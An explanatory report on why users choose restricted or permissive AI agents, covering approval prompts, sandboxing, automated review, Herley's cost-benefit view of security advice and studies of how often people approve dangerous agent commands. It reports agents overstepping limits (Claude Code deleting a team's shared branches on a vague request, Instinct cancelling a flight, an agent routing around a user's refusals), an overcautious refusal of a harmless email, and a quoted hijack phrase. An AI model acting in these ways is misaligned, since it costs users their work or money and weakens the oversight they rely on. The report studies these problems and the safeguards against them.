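# User demand for safety-constrained AI agents and their more permissive competitors

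## What restricted and permissive agents are, and whom the restrictions protect

An AI agent is a program, built around a language model, that carries out tasks on its user's behalf by running commands, editing files, filling in web forms, sending messages and spending money. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) defines one as an AI that makes plans, works through many steps with uncertain outcomes and interacts with its environment "with little to no human oversight". A chatbot, by contrast, produces text and leaves any action to the reader. Providers differ considerably in how much they let their agents do. Some agents ask before they act, decline certain tasks or work in a sealed-off part of the computer, while others act without these restrictions.

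*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) catalogued 30 widely used products. To count as an agent, a product had to do most of a task alone, break a general goal into steps (using an outside tool at least three times without step-by-step instructions), have write access to a computer, and adapt to new tasks. Write access matters most for safety because it lets an agent do damage itself, whereas a chatbot usually does harm when a person acts on its output, for instance by running malicious code the chatbot wrote. The damage is often minor. AARP, the American association for older people, recalls that Operator, an early OpenAI agent, spent $31 on a dozen eggs when the Washington Post columnist Geoffrey Fowler tried it.

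None of this requires malice or a malfunction. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) compares the problem to writing contracts. An instruction can't spell out everything the user would and wouldn't want, just as a contract can't cover every contingency. The agent fills the gaps, sometimes wrongly.

### One errand, run both ways

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a case from the company's incident log in which a user asked the agent, Claude Code, to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a project's code. Software teams keep some on each person's own machine and some on a server that the whole team shares. Claude Code listed the branches on the shared server, picked out the ones that fitted a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

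A restricted agent can catch this in several ways. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, Claude Code in Manual mode stops before most commands, so the programmer would see the deletion coming and could refuse it. In auto mode, a second model checks the command in the user's place. It would block this one because the request was vague and the deletion irreversible, and Claude would then look for a safer route or wait for the user to name the exact branches. Codex, OpenAI's competing agent, relies first on limits to what it can access. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* explains that, by default, Codex has no network access and can write only inside the project folder, except for the part that stores the branches, which is read-only. It would have to ask permission to go outside these limits before deleting anything on the server.

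Claude Code has a mode that bypasses permissions, and Codex has a full-access setting with neither isolation nor approvals. Given the same task in either mode, the agent runs the delete command without asking. The programmer gets a tidy project without interruption if the agent guessed right, but a colleague later discovers the loss if it didn't. Permissive agents appeal to users because the good outcome is probably much more common across a day's work. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of prompts and estimates that most prompts concern safe, routine commands.

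A safety-constrained agent, or restricted agent for short, is one whose provider limits what it will do. A permissive agent does the same kind of work with fewer such limits, or lets the user switch them off easily. Claude Code is restricted by default, but one setting makes it permissive, so the "permissive rival" may be the product the user already has. That setting, bypass mode, still leaves a few permission prompts and doesn't change which requests the underlying model refuses.

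Travel booking shows the same split between companies. Staufer and colleagues found that at the end of 2025, OpenAI's ChatGPT agent needed the user's approval at checkout, while Perplexity's Comet, a browser with a built-in agent, continued on its own once the user had started it. OpenAI has since withdrawn the ChatGPT agent, and its restrictions never covered everything it did. Michael and Roesner tested it in the early summer of 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) and found no way to set permissions for its remote browser, where it opened Gmail without asking. OpenAI's ordinary chat mode required approval to do the same.

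Permissive agents tend to make mistakes like the one with the eggs, but more expensive. *A 23-year-old's AI assistant is now seeking a valuation near Lufthansa's* (Direct Message News, 2026) reports that Instinct, a consumer agent, cancelled a user's flight in the middle of a query and ran up a $200 no-show fee at a restaurant. The outlet is minor, so the story deserves some caution, but confirmation prompts are meant to prevent both kinds of loss.

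### The kinds of restriction

An approval prompt asks the user to allow or deny one action before the agent takes it. Coding agents in the *Index* ask before editing files and running commands. Browser agents that ask do so only at risky steps such as logins and payments. Each prompt takes a little of the user's attention. Prompts are the clearest example of friction, which is the time, attention and work a user loses because of a safeguard.

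Isolation, or sandboxing, confines the agent to part of the computer to limit the damage a bad command can do. It requires no effort from the user until a task needs something outside the sandbox. The effort can then be considerable, because somebody has to configure each new tool or website. Staufer and colleagues found documentation of it for only 9 of their 30 agents. Automated review, the approach of Claude Code's auto mode, uses a model to approve actions in place of the user. This reduces the friction to a short delay, some extra computing and an occasional block on a harmless action.

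Some restrictions make an agent refuse a task outright. AARP notes that OpenAI trained the ChatGPT agent to refuse bank transfers, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* adds a list of websites the agent would not visit. Agents can also refuse harmless requests. Michael and Roesner asked ChatGPT to send an email that began "Ignore all previous instructions", a phrase typical of attempts to hijack an agent. ChatGPT declined on safety grounds, although the email was harmless and the request was their own.

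The last type of restriction is identity and age checks, which require users to prove who they are or how old they are before they can use a feature. The friction comes partly from filling in forms and partly from handing over personal data. People without the right documents can't use the feature.

### Whom each one protects

Anthropic's documentation lists several dozen actions that auto mode blocks by default. Most would harm the user or the user's employer, such as destroying files that existed before the session, discarding uncommitted changes, or printing a live password into a file. But the reviewer also blocks actions that would harm others, such as running commands on a shared computing cluster that would affect other people's jobs, or pushing other people's personal data to a public site. OpenAI describes the purpose of its own automated review as stopping serious or irreversible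 harm to the user or organization, so it also mainly protects the customer.

Refusals lean the other way. If an agent declines to write a fraudulent invoice or break into a server, it does nothing for the person who asked. The beneficiary is a stranger who will never know about it. (The bank-transfer refusal is an exception, as it mostly guards the user's own account.)

Restrictions can also protect the provider from lawsuits and damage to its reputation. Amazon threatened legal action over Comet because the browser did not identify itself as an agent. OpenAI cited compliance, along with security and safety, as a reason for its list of forbidden websites. Sometimes an outside company sets the restriction. In November 2026, according to CBS News' *United Airlines bans AI agents from booking flights on behalf of travelers*, the airline cited security risks and possible breaches of federal rules.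 A travel agent that respects such a ban protects its maker and perhaps the airline, but it doesn't make the booking the traveller wanted.

| Restriction | Who bears the friction | Who mainly benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Approval prompt | The user, at every prompt | The user; colleagues where files or servers are shared |
| Isolation | The user or the employer's administrator, whenever a task needs outside access | The user and employer; outsiders the agent can no longer reach |
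| Automated review | The user, through short delays and false blocks | The user and employer; to a lesser degree colleagues and people whose data they hold |
| Refusal | Anyone whose request it stops, honest or not | Potential victims of fraud or hacking; the provider; now and then the user |
| Identity or age check | Every user who wants the feature, most of all those without documents | Potential victims; minors; the provider |

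These are tendencies, and a single rule can fit several cells. The branch deletion would have hurt both the programmer and their colleagues. A rule can also protect one user and only annoy another. Michael and Roesner give the example of an agent that sends passport details only to recognised airlines. This rule is too strict for a traveller who wants to use a specialist booking service, and too lax for one who never wants the details sent.

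### Why the beneficiary matters

Suppose the provider let users turn off every restriction. Someone who has lost a week of work to a bad delete would have a reason to leave isolation on. They might still turn it off if the friction were bad enough or the danger seemed remote, but they would bear both the friction and the risk themselves. A refusal to help with hacking also causes the user friction, but it protects someone else, who has no say in whether the user turns it off.

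An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the person who makes the choice. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) treats externalities as one of the main market failures in AI. Many harms fall on third parties, and companies have less reason to spend money on preventing harm that is diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. The report's example is software that makes sexual images of people without their consent, where the product's price doesn't reflect the harm to the victim.

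Even honest users can come to prefer a more permissive agent. They never wanted a fraudulent invoice, so an agent's refusal to produce one does them no harm but almost no good, and a few mistaken blocks can then be enough to make a less restricted agent look better. Conscience and fear of the law work against this, as do employers. If an agent deletes a colleague's branches, the company bears the loss, so it has a reason to insist on limits that an individual employee would drop. Administrators can turn off auto mode across an organisation, and where a customer has applied the configuration for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, Claude Code starts in Manual mode unless something else sets the mode.

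Accidents are bad publicity, so AI providers have some self-interest in preventing them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a single provider that sells access to several competing firms, such as travel agencies with customer-service chatbots. When the chatbot gives a customer bad advice about a cancellation, the agency is fined or its reputation suffers, but the loss affects the provider only through the fee it can negotiate. Because the provider doesn't capture the full gain from making the model safer, it may invest less than would be best for the industry or for the market as a whole.

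That is a reason to doubt self-interest, though the model covers ordinary errors and leaves out catastrophes. It also assumes that more safety investment never makes the product less useful, whereas most of what users of restricted agents complain about is friction. If safety measures add friction, the provider's position gets worse, since a safer product may also be less popular. Bengio and colleagues describe a similar pressure on release dates, where a company that delays a model for more testing risks losing market share to less cautious competitors.

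How quickly users would leave depends partly on defaults and switching costs. A default is the setting or product a user gets without making a choice. When Anthropic began moving its individual and team subscribers from approval prompts to automated review in August 2026, those who had never changed the setting got a different kind of restriction by default. A switching cost is whatever a user loses or must spend to move to another provider, such as saved preferences, connected accounts, habits, or the rest of a prepaid subscription. High switching costs let a provider impose more friction before users leave.

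Users can also multi-home, which means using two or more competing providers at the same time. They can use the restricted agent for everyday work and a permissive one for whatever the first won't do. Claude Code's automated review blocks the agent from launching another company's with its approvals and isolation turned off, but it can't stop the user from doing so by hand in a second window.

This leaves the questions of whether a provider that imposes restrictions can keep enough users to stay in business, and whether the restrictions still protect anyone if users take the blocked tasks elsewhere. A provider might keep nearly every customer and earn healthy revenue while the few requests that would have hurt a stranger all go to a competitor. Restrictions that protect users still work for those who stay, and those who leave mostly put themselves at risk. But when restrictions are meant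 to protect third parties, the victim is no better off once a single permissive agent is good enough and easy enough to reach.

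## Why users may rationally bypass safeguards

In *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009), Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley argued that it made economic sense for ordinary internet users to ignore security advice from banks, websites and experts, as they mostly did. Someone who approves every prompt from an AI agent without reading it, or turns the prompts off, looks careless but is treating a newer safeguard in much the same way.

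### Herley's arithmetic

Everyone who follows a piece of security advice has to make an effort, usually every day. Only the people who would otherwise have become victims benefit, and the benefit can't be larger than the harm they would have suffered. If victims are rare, the daily effort has to be tiny for the advice to be worth following.

Herley's example is an attack that hits 1% of users a year and takes each victim 10 hours to clean up. Averaged over all users, that is six minutes per person per year, or about one second per day. Advice that takes longer than that to follow each day wastes more time than the attack does, even if it stops the attack completely.

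Suppose an attack does harm H to each victim, and some advice lowers a user's yearly chance of becoming a victim by Δp. The advice is worth following only if it costs the user less than Δp·H a year. Herley complained that security experts instead recommended anything that reduced the risk at all, which treats users' time as free. Valuing time at twice the minimum wage, he estimated that one hour from each of the 180 million American adults online was worth $2.6 billion.

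Herley worked through three cases. The first was passwords, which websites required to be long, varied, unwritten, changed often and different for every site. A typical user had 25 accounts but only six or seven passwords, so following the last rule alone would have meant remembering almost four times as many. Yet a fake login page or a program that records keystrokes captures a strong password as easily as a weak one. Herley used all of PayPal's fraud losses as an upper limit on the benefit. He put them at $8.8 million across 70 million active users, which is less than 13 cents each, or about a minute a year at the minimum wage. (The estimate is rough. He quotes a fraud rate of 0.41% but calculates with 0.49%, and correcting this reduces the minute only to 52 seconds.) Banks also refunded most stolen money, so the user's own saving was even smaller.

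Experts also taught people to read web addresses to spot phishing sites, which imitate a real company's login page. As attackers adapted, users had to watch for addresses made of numbers, then for a digit 1 in place of a letter l, then for a genuine company name in the wrong part of the address. About 0.37% of users fell victim to phishing each year, and at 10 hours per victim, the average loss was 2.22 minutes per user. Reading addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times the average loss.

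Certificate warnings did worst of all. A browser shows one when it can't verify a website's identity, which might mean somebody is intercepting the connection. The cause was nearly always a legitimate site with an expired or badly configured certificate. Most phishing sites didn't use certificates, so they didn't trigger the warning. Herley found no evidence that a certificate warning had ever saved anyone from harm and concluded that practically all of them were false alarms.

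Herley's numbers are old, and some were guesses to begin with, but his argument still holds up well. In November 2025, security professionals published *An Open Letter* (2025) asking employers and journalists to drop outdated tips such as avoiding public Wi-Fi, arguing that large-scale attacks of that kind are now very rare. More than 80 people signed it, according to CyberScoop's *This campaign aims to tackle persistent security myths*. The letter covers everyday people and small businesses and explicitly excludes individuals at high risk. Herley similarly allowed that much of the advice was sound in itself, but he wanted less of it, ranked by importance and aimed where possible at the people most likely to become victims.

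The "externalities" in his title are the users' efforts, since the people who write the advice decide how much work it demands and users have to do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) make the same complaint about AI agents in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*. They argue that developers and the companies that deploy agents should share the job of overseeing them, but that it now falls almost entirely on users, who are told to "review" and "double-check" with hardly any tools for doing so.

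### Rules that get in the way of work

Unlike Herley, who reasoned from totals, other researchers asked people why they broke the rules. For *Users Are Not the Enemy*, Adams and Sasse (1999) collected 139 questionnaires about passwords and interviewed 30 people at a technology company and a construction company. Half of the questionnaire respondents said they wrote their passwords down, and the other half left the question blank, so the true share may have been higher. One employee said he had to write his down because the company made him change it every month. Others kept one word and added a number that they increased with each change.

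Staff also bypassed rules that didn't fit the way they worked. The technology company required individual passwords for group work, but its employees thought shared ones made more sense. One user had a different motive for sharing, and carried out certain transactions under colleagues' passwords so that they would be blamed if anything went wrong.

These interviews support Herley's view of how much effort security takes, but they fit less well with his view of its benefits. He believed that users understood the risks better than experts did, whereas Adams and Sasse found that employees' ideas about threats were often badly wrong. One manager thought hacking wasn't a problem because he had never seen any. Others assumed that attackers targeted specific people and would ignore anyone unimportant. But people took care when they could see a threat. At the construction company, where everyone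 knew security was poor, users were exemplary with their own passwords.

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) draws on interviews with 17 employees of two large companies and proposes that each person has a limited amount of effort to spend on security. Employees weigh a rule's burdens and benefits to themselves, along with what they think it does for the organisation. They comply up to a point, after which compliance declines. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, adds that the perceived burden matters more than the measurable one, and that it builds up from one task to the next. Her examples of how people respond when it becomes too great include using devices that move a computer's mouse to stop the screen from locking. *Comply or die is dead* reports the same conflict between security and productive work, based on interviews with 126 employees.

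The budget makes Herley's test harder to pass. A user might skip a one-second check that would be worth doing on its own, because passwords and software updates have already used up the day's patience. An agent's approval prompts draw on the same patience as the employer's other demands, which the company designing the prompts doesn't see.

### What it costs to read one prompt

Herley's test carries over to a single approval prompt. Reading the prompt costs t·w, the time it takes multiplied by the value of the user's time. The return depends on the chance q that the action is dangerous, the chance d that the reader catches it, the loss L if it goes ahead, and the user's share of that loss, s. Reading pays only if

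t·w < q·d·s·L

Here q·d plays the part of Herley's Δp, and s·L the part of H.

In an illustrative case, reading a prompt takes five seconds, which costs 8.3 cents at $60 an hour. The loss from a dangerous command is $1,000, and the user bears all of it (s = 1). The chance that reading catches the danger, d, is set at 0.136 because people caught 13.6% of disguised dangerous commands in a test that Anthropic reported. Reading a dangerous prompt then saves the user $136 on average, so reading is worthwhile only if more than about 1 prompt in 1,630 is dangerous. If the user bears a tenth of the loss, the threshold rises to about 1 in 163.

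The catch rate matters just as much, and it can vary. *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* (Wauters, 2026) analysed some 40,000 plays of a timed browser game in which people approve or deny an agent's commands. The average player caught about two threats in three. But players knew it was a test, about 34% of the commands were threats, and some of the threats were blatant. People probably catch less when threats are rare and unexpected, which would give them even less reason to read the commands.

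| Case | Reading pays if the dangerous share is above |
|---|---|
| 5 seconds, $1,000 loss, all of it the user's, 13.6% caught | 1 in 1,630 |
| The user bears a tenth of the loss | 1 in 163 |
| The prompt takes 30 seconds to understand | 1 in 272 |
| The reader catches two-thirds of dangerous actions | about 1 in 8,000 |

When users bear only part of the damage an agent causes, bypassing a safeguard can be sensible for them but worse for everyone together. Suppose 1 prompt in 500 is dangerous. Reading a prompt then prevents 27 cents of damage on average and takes 8.3 cents of the user's time, so it is well worthwhile overall. But a user who bears a tenth of the damage saves less than 3 cents by reading and does better to click through. The programmer in the last section whose agent deletes branches from a shared server is in roughly this position, since colleagues lose most of the work.

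Small delays also add up. A hundred prompts a day at five seconds each take more than eight minutes, compared with one second a day in Herley's example. Even a prompt that the user approves unread takes a click and keeps the agent waiting. For someone who never reads them, d is zero and the prompts add effort and delay without any benefit, so it makes sense to turn them off or use an agent that doesn't ask.

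Sometimes even reading a prompt carefully wouldn't tell users what they are approving. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), a study of reports of agents damaging files, points out that prompts usually show a command but not what it will do to the user's files. A request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the script contains. To find out what that code does, the user would have to open the script, which takes minutes.

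The formula treats all prompts alike, but users don't have to. Suppose only 1 prompt in 5,000 is dangerous, but all the dangerous ones are among the 2% that delete or send something. According to the first row of the table, reading every prompt would be a waste of time. But within that 2%, 1 prompt in 100 is dangerous, so reading those is clearly worth the time. A rational user would therefore skim most prompts and stop at the few that look risky. This works against mistakes by the agent, but much less well against a dangerous command that somebody has disguised as a routine one.

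### Whether users really calculate

Users' behaviour alone can't confirm Herley's inference that they had weighed the drawbacks of following advice, because people who never thought about the risk would also ignore the advice.

Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018), in *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, used small sums of real money to test whether users bypass safeguards rationally. They gave online workers a simulated bank account that could hold up to $5 and told them the chance (1%, 20% or 50%) that a simulated hack would empty it. Participants could turn on two-factor authentication, which requires a code from the user's phone at each login, and were told whether it would remove 50% or 90% of the risk. Turning it on was rational if the expected saving was worth more than the extra time. At a 1% risk and 50% protection, the expected saving was 2.5 cents, which was too little. At a 50%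 risk and 90% protection, it was $2.25.

About half of the participants (48%) chose correctly the first time, and 58% did so in a second round. They did best when the risk was high. In the first round 63% of those facing the highest risk chose correctly, compared with 33% of those facing the lowest. Two-factor authentication never paid at the lowest risk, so by this count two-thirds of that group took a precaution that cost them more than it saved. That is the opposite of the mistake that experts usually accuse users of making. (It also fits oddly with the paper's own regression, in which people were more likely to turn on protection when the stated risk was higher.)

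The best predictor of a participant's second choice was the first one. It explained 35% of the variation alone, and adding login times and the stated risks brought this to 61%. So people did respond to login times and risks, but habit influenced them more. Redmiles and colleagues call this bounded rationality, which seems a fairer description than either Herley's calculating user or the oblivious user he argued against. The experimenters also told participants the odds, an advantage that nobody using an agent has.

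Experiments with agents give less support to the idea that users bypass safeguards by calculation. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) put 113 people without software backgrounds in charge of an agent for a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which suggests that they wanted to decide case by case. When prompted, they let most of the unrequested actions through. They had approved 133 of the 148 that went ahead.

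More than a third of the actions were out of bounds, so checking them should have been worth a few seconds of attention. However, the losses were imaginary, so participants lost nothing by approving these actions, and some may have thought the agent was being helpful. The experiment shows that people can ask for control without exercising it, but it can't show how they behave when their own money is at stake.

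Evidence from working programmers is mixed. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, suggests that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or the need to keep moving, so it doesn't necessarily show that trust has grown. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced users of Claude Code turned on automatic approval more often than other users but also interrupted the agent more often. The interruptions suggest that they were still paying attention. They seem to have shifted their attention from individual commands to the overall course of the work, perhaps because they expected it to be more useful there.

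Rare, very large losses are harder to fit into Herley's account. He argued that experts frighten people with the worst case when users care about the average, and the average was a reasonable guide for the harms he studied. Phishing victims lost some hours but usually got their money back. An agent with access to a company's main database can do far more damage. If 1 prompt in 5,000 threatens a $1,000 loss, the catch rate is the same 13.6%, and the user bears the whole loss, reading a prompt is worth less than 3 cents, which is less than it costs. Adding a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $1 million loss raises the value of reading by $1.36 a prompt, about 16 times the cost.

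A programmer who sees 100 prompts a day would see one with a million dollars at stake about once in four years of work. Until then, the programmer would have reason to conclude, wrongly, that reading prompts is a waste of time. The average loss per prompt is still the right measure, but users can't learn it from their own history when most of it comes from an event they haven't yet seen. Someone whom the loss would ruin also has reason to give up more than the average loss to avoid it, as people do when they buy insurance.

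### Warnings that people heed

*Alice in Warningland* (Akhawe and Felt, 2013) showed that users don't ignore every security warning, so improving warnings may be worthwhile. The study measured how often people continued to a site after seeing a warning, using data that Firefox and Chrome collected from consenting users in mid-2013. The data covered 25.4 million warnings.

| Warning | Firefox | Chrome |
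|---|---|---|
| Site may install malicious software | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Site may be a phishing page | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate problem | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Earlier laboratory studies had found that users bypassed Firefox certificate warnings much more often, between 55% and 80% of the time for a similar design. In one of these studies, over 40% of participants said the laboratory had influenced them, because they felt safe there or wanted to finish the task.

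The field data are mostly compatible with Herley's argument, though they refute the idea that users are oblivious. Warnings about malicious software and phishing were almost always correct, and most people obeyed them. Certificate warnings were often false alarms, and people ignored them much more often. Accuracy seems to be the biggest difference between warnings people obey and warnings they ignore, and it is what a calculating user would care about.

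How often a warning appears also matters. The most common certificate error in Chrome, an unrecognised issuer, made up 56% of certificate warnings. Users clicked through 82% of these warnings, compared with 57% of those for expired certificates, which were about a third as common. They also dismissed the more common warning faster. Akhawe and Felt read this as a sign of fatigue, though an unrecognised issuer may have surprised people less because a site with that problem shows the warning on every visit.

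The wording on the first screen had some effect, but anything behind a link had almost none. Chrome named the specific error in its main warning, and the click-through rate varied with the error. Firefox named the error in a second window, where it made little difference. Users opened Chrome's "Help me understand" link in 1.6% of cases. Extra clicks were also a weak deterrent, apparently because users had already decided to proceed. Of the Firefox users who had made the first two clicks needed to get past a certificate warning, 84% made the third.

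Design does not explain the whole gap between the two browsers. Firefox remembered a user's exceptions while Chrome repeated the warning at every visit, which pushes up Chrome's rate even if people end up on the same sites. Chrome also did not let users bypass the warning on some important sites, and Akhawe and Felt estimate that this could explain up to 15 of the 37 percentage points.

Technical skill didn't make people more careful. Firefox users clicked through 35% of phishing warnings on Linux, an operating system popular with programmers, compared with 9% on Windows, although Linux offers no extra protection against phishing. Linux users may have trusted themselves to recognise a fake page. Early users of coding agents are also largely technically skilled.

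An approval prompt in a coding agent is much like Chrome's certificate warning. It appears many times a day, nearly always before something harmless, and often shows a raw command without indicating what could go wrong. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that prompts show whether an action can be undone, which would at least give the user some idea of L. People can be more attentive when an agent gives them something worth reading. Claude Code users, who approve nearly every prompt, reject 39% of the plans that the agent shows them before starting a task, according to Anthropic. Many of those rejections probably concern the quality of the plan rather than its safety, but users must be looking at the plans to reject so many.

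## How people handle approval prompts from agents

According to Anthropic's figures from August 2026, Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent shows them before a task, but only 3% of its permission requests during the work. Most of these users write software, so they can judge a command better than most people.

### Approvals, standing rules and sessions without prompts

The 97% approval rate doesn't measure how many prompts people read. A user who read every request and rejected 3% would have the same approval rate as one who read none and rejected 3% at random. Anthropic believes many users approve by reflex, which could easily be true even if most requests are harmless.

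Claude Code lets users write standing rules that allow the agent to run a type of command without asking. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written one for shell commands, which are typed instructions that let an agent do almost anything on a computer. About 5% allowed every shell command. Another 43% allowed anything run through a general-purpose language such as Python, which is nearly as broad because an agent can write a Python program to delete files or send data. If both figures are shares of all active command-line users, as they seem to be, almost everyone who wrote a rule wrote one with hardly any limits. The share of users with such rules was rising by about 5 percentage points every five weeks.

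Many people skip approval prompts altogether. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started in bypass mode, and about 62% of users had either tried that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command.

People who find approval prompts a nuisance turn them off, and people who write standing rules no longer see prompts for the requests they were happiest to approve. The remaining prompts should therefore go to more patient users and concern more doubtful commands, which should lower the approval rate. But Anthropic put the rate at 93% in March 2026, and by August it was 97%. This is only weak evidence that users paid less attention, because the two figures may not cover the same prompts and newer models may propose more sensible commands.

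Users also reject plans more often than commands, which suggests that they read plans more carefully. But a plan is probably wrong much more often than a command is dangerous, so someone who read both with equal care would still reject more plans. Still, people are likely to read plans because they are in ordinary language, come once per task, and arrive before the user has settled into other work. Users also have opinions about whether a plan will get them what they wanted. Rejecting a bad plan can save the user an hour of the agent going in the wrong direction, whereas denying a command usually just holds up the job.

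*From Delegation to Action Approval*, a survey of 203 developers in August and September 2026, found a similar split between how developers check an agent's output and how they check its actions. Participants were recruited through LinkedIn, referrals and the research platform Prolific. Of these developers, 64% said they often approved at least one of seven kinds of action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote and 67% among the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. Developers who review code carefully therefore don't seem to be more careful about approving commands. More developers said they intervened when the agent misunderstood the task (about 65%) than when it was about to run a risky or destructive command (34%).

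### How habits change with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports that experienced users of Claude Code use automatic approval more often but also interrupt more. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with no manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was more than 40%. People with around ten sessions interrupted the agent in 5% of turns (a turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops), while experienced users did so in about 9%.

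Anthropic thinks experienced users have switched from checking each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, but they seem to watch mostly for problems with the quality of the work. Claude itself sorted a sample of 500,000 interruptions by cause. The most common reason was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Danger wasn't among the common reasons. Interrupting is also a poor defence against a deletion, which may finish before the user has read about it.

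Part of the rise may come from heavy users who wanted fewer prompts from the start. The study covered accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day.

The developer survey showed no sign that experienced users make up for looser approval with closer attention elsewhere. Respondents who gave their agents more independence also tended to approve more actions without close review, a pattern that held for 48 of the 77 combinations of activity and action tested. They were no more likely to use other safeguards, such as restricting the agent's access.

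### A dangerous command among the routine ones

To find out whether people would notice a bad request, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work on a coding project set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous would run even if the tester approved.

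Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6%, refused to approve a dangerous command. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that testers had approved, while testers blocked 6 that it would have allowed. So 110 commands got past both, and combining the testers' refusals with auto mode's blocks would have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison pointed out that auto mode would still have let 11% of the dangerous commands through.

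Testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This looks like approval fatigue, in which users pay less attention after many prompts and eventually approve without reading. However, each session contained only one dangerous command, so the comparison is between testers who saw it at different points, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest. Fatigue within the session also can't be the main problem, because about five in six testers approved the command even early in the session.

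The result comes from a company that sells auto mode and was announcing it as the default, so independent replication would be useful. The design probably also made people look more careless than they are at work. Testers had none of their own files at risk and may have wanted to finish the session and collect their pay. On the other hand, they knew they were being evaluated, which usually makes people more careful. The 13.6% figure is best read as showing how people treat prompts when nothing of theirs is at stake. It is an unreliable guide to how a programmer would treat a command that affects their employer's database.

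Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, all from users who had agreed to let it use their data. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for and that was at least as serious as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work, so the quality of review may not explain the gap. Still, people sometimes approve serious damage on real projects.

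People do sometimes stop a dangerous action. For an earlier test of auto mode, Anthropic collected 52 dangerous actions from its own employees' sessions, partly by looking for ones that an employee had denied. Auto mode missed 17% of them. Anthropic said then that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully approves every action by hand. The experiment suggests that such people are rare, or at least that few were among the testers.

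### What practitioners say they do

People describe themselves as much more careful than the testers were. *Let the Agent Do It?* interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026, then surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered questions about permissions, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% said they skimmed them and 20.6% said they approved by default. Respondents could choose more than one answer. About 70% said they paid close attention to permissions.

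Respondents also claimed to be selective, with 76.6% saying they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% at requests they didn't expect. But 86% of the testers approved a clearly dangerous command in the middle of routine work, which a selective user should catch. The two groups differ, and people who volunteer for an unpaid survey about permissions probably care more about them than most. Still, the gap is so wide that at least some respondents must be describing what they intend to do rather than what they actually do.

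A third of the respondents admitted they had become less careful over time, which is probably an underestimate, according to the study. One practitioner said in an interview that they had worried about permissions at first, but the requests were always similar and "after that, I stopped caring". Another said prompts defeated the purpose of a faster tool "because every 10 seconds I have to click something". A third practitioner did read the requests and found it exhausting. This person once refused several while debugging with Codex, and the agent then stopped asking and continued another way. The user could not tell whether the new approach complied with the refusals.

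Knowing about the risks doesn't seem to make people review agents' actions more closely. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that 73% of developers knew of at least one security or privacy incident or worrying practice involving agents. Of these, 70% often approved some kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, since heavy users might both hear of more incidents and click through more prompts.

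The 65 developers who worked on safety-critical systems, where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm, also reported approving six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than others did. This is worrying if they do review less closely. But the difference may partly reflect honesty, since people who work under strict safety rules may be quicker to count their own reviews as inadequate.

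### Prompts in plain language

The people without software backgrounds who supervised Yan's simulated day did much better than the professional testers. Yan compared the group that wrote standing rules with two others. One approved or denied each of the 18 actions. In the other, a model let 8 routine actions through and sent the remaining 10 to the user, including all 7 that were out of bounds.

| Setting | Unwanted actions among the prompts | Unwanted actions stopped |
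|---|---|---|
| Testers on a coding project | One per session | 13.6% |
| Simulated day, user decides every action | 7 of 18 | 60% |
| Simulated day, model handles routine actions | 7 of 10 | 54% |
| Simulated day, user-written rules | Depended on the rules | 40%, including automatic blocks |
| Timed browser game (Wauters) | About a third | About two-thirds |

People stopped most of the bad actions in experiments where these were common, but few where they were rare. This is consistent with people being more attentive when checking reveals problems more often, and bad actions are even rarer in real use. But the experiments differ in too many ways for the table to isolate a cause, and an unrequested $12 insurance policy isn't dangerous in the way that a destructive command is.

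Wording probably mattered as well. Yan's prompts described each action in plain language, including the data, recipient or amount of money involved, and people responded to the content. When people had to decide on every action, 88% allowed the agent to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked it to do, but only 21% let it post publicly that they were travelling. About a third let it read private messages or permanently delete an old timesheet.

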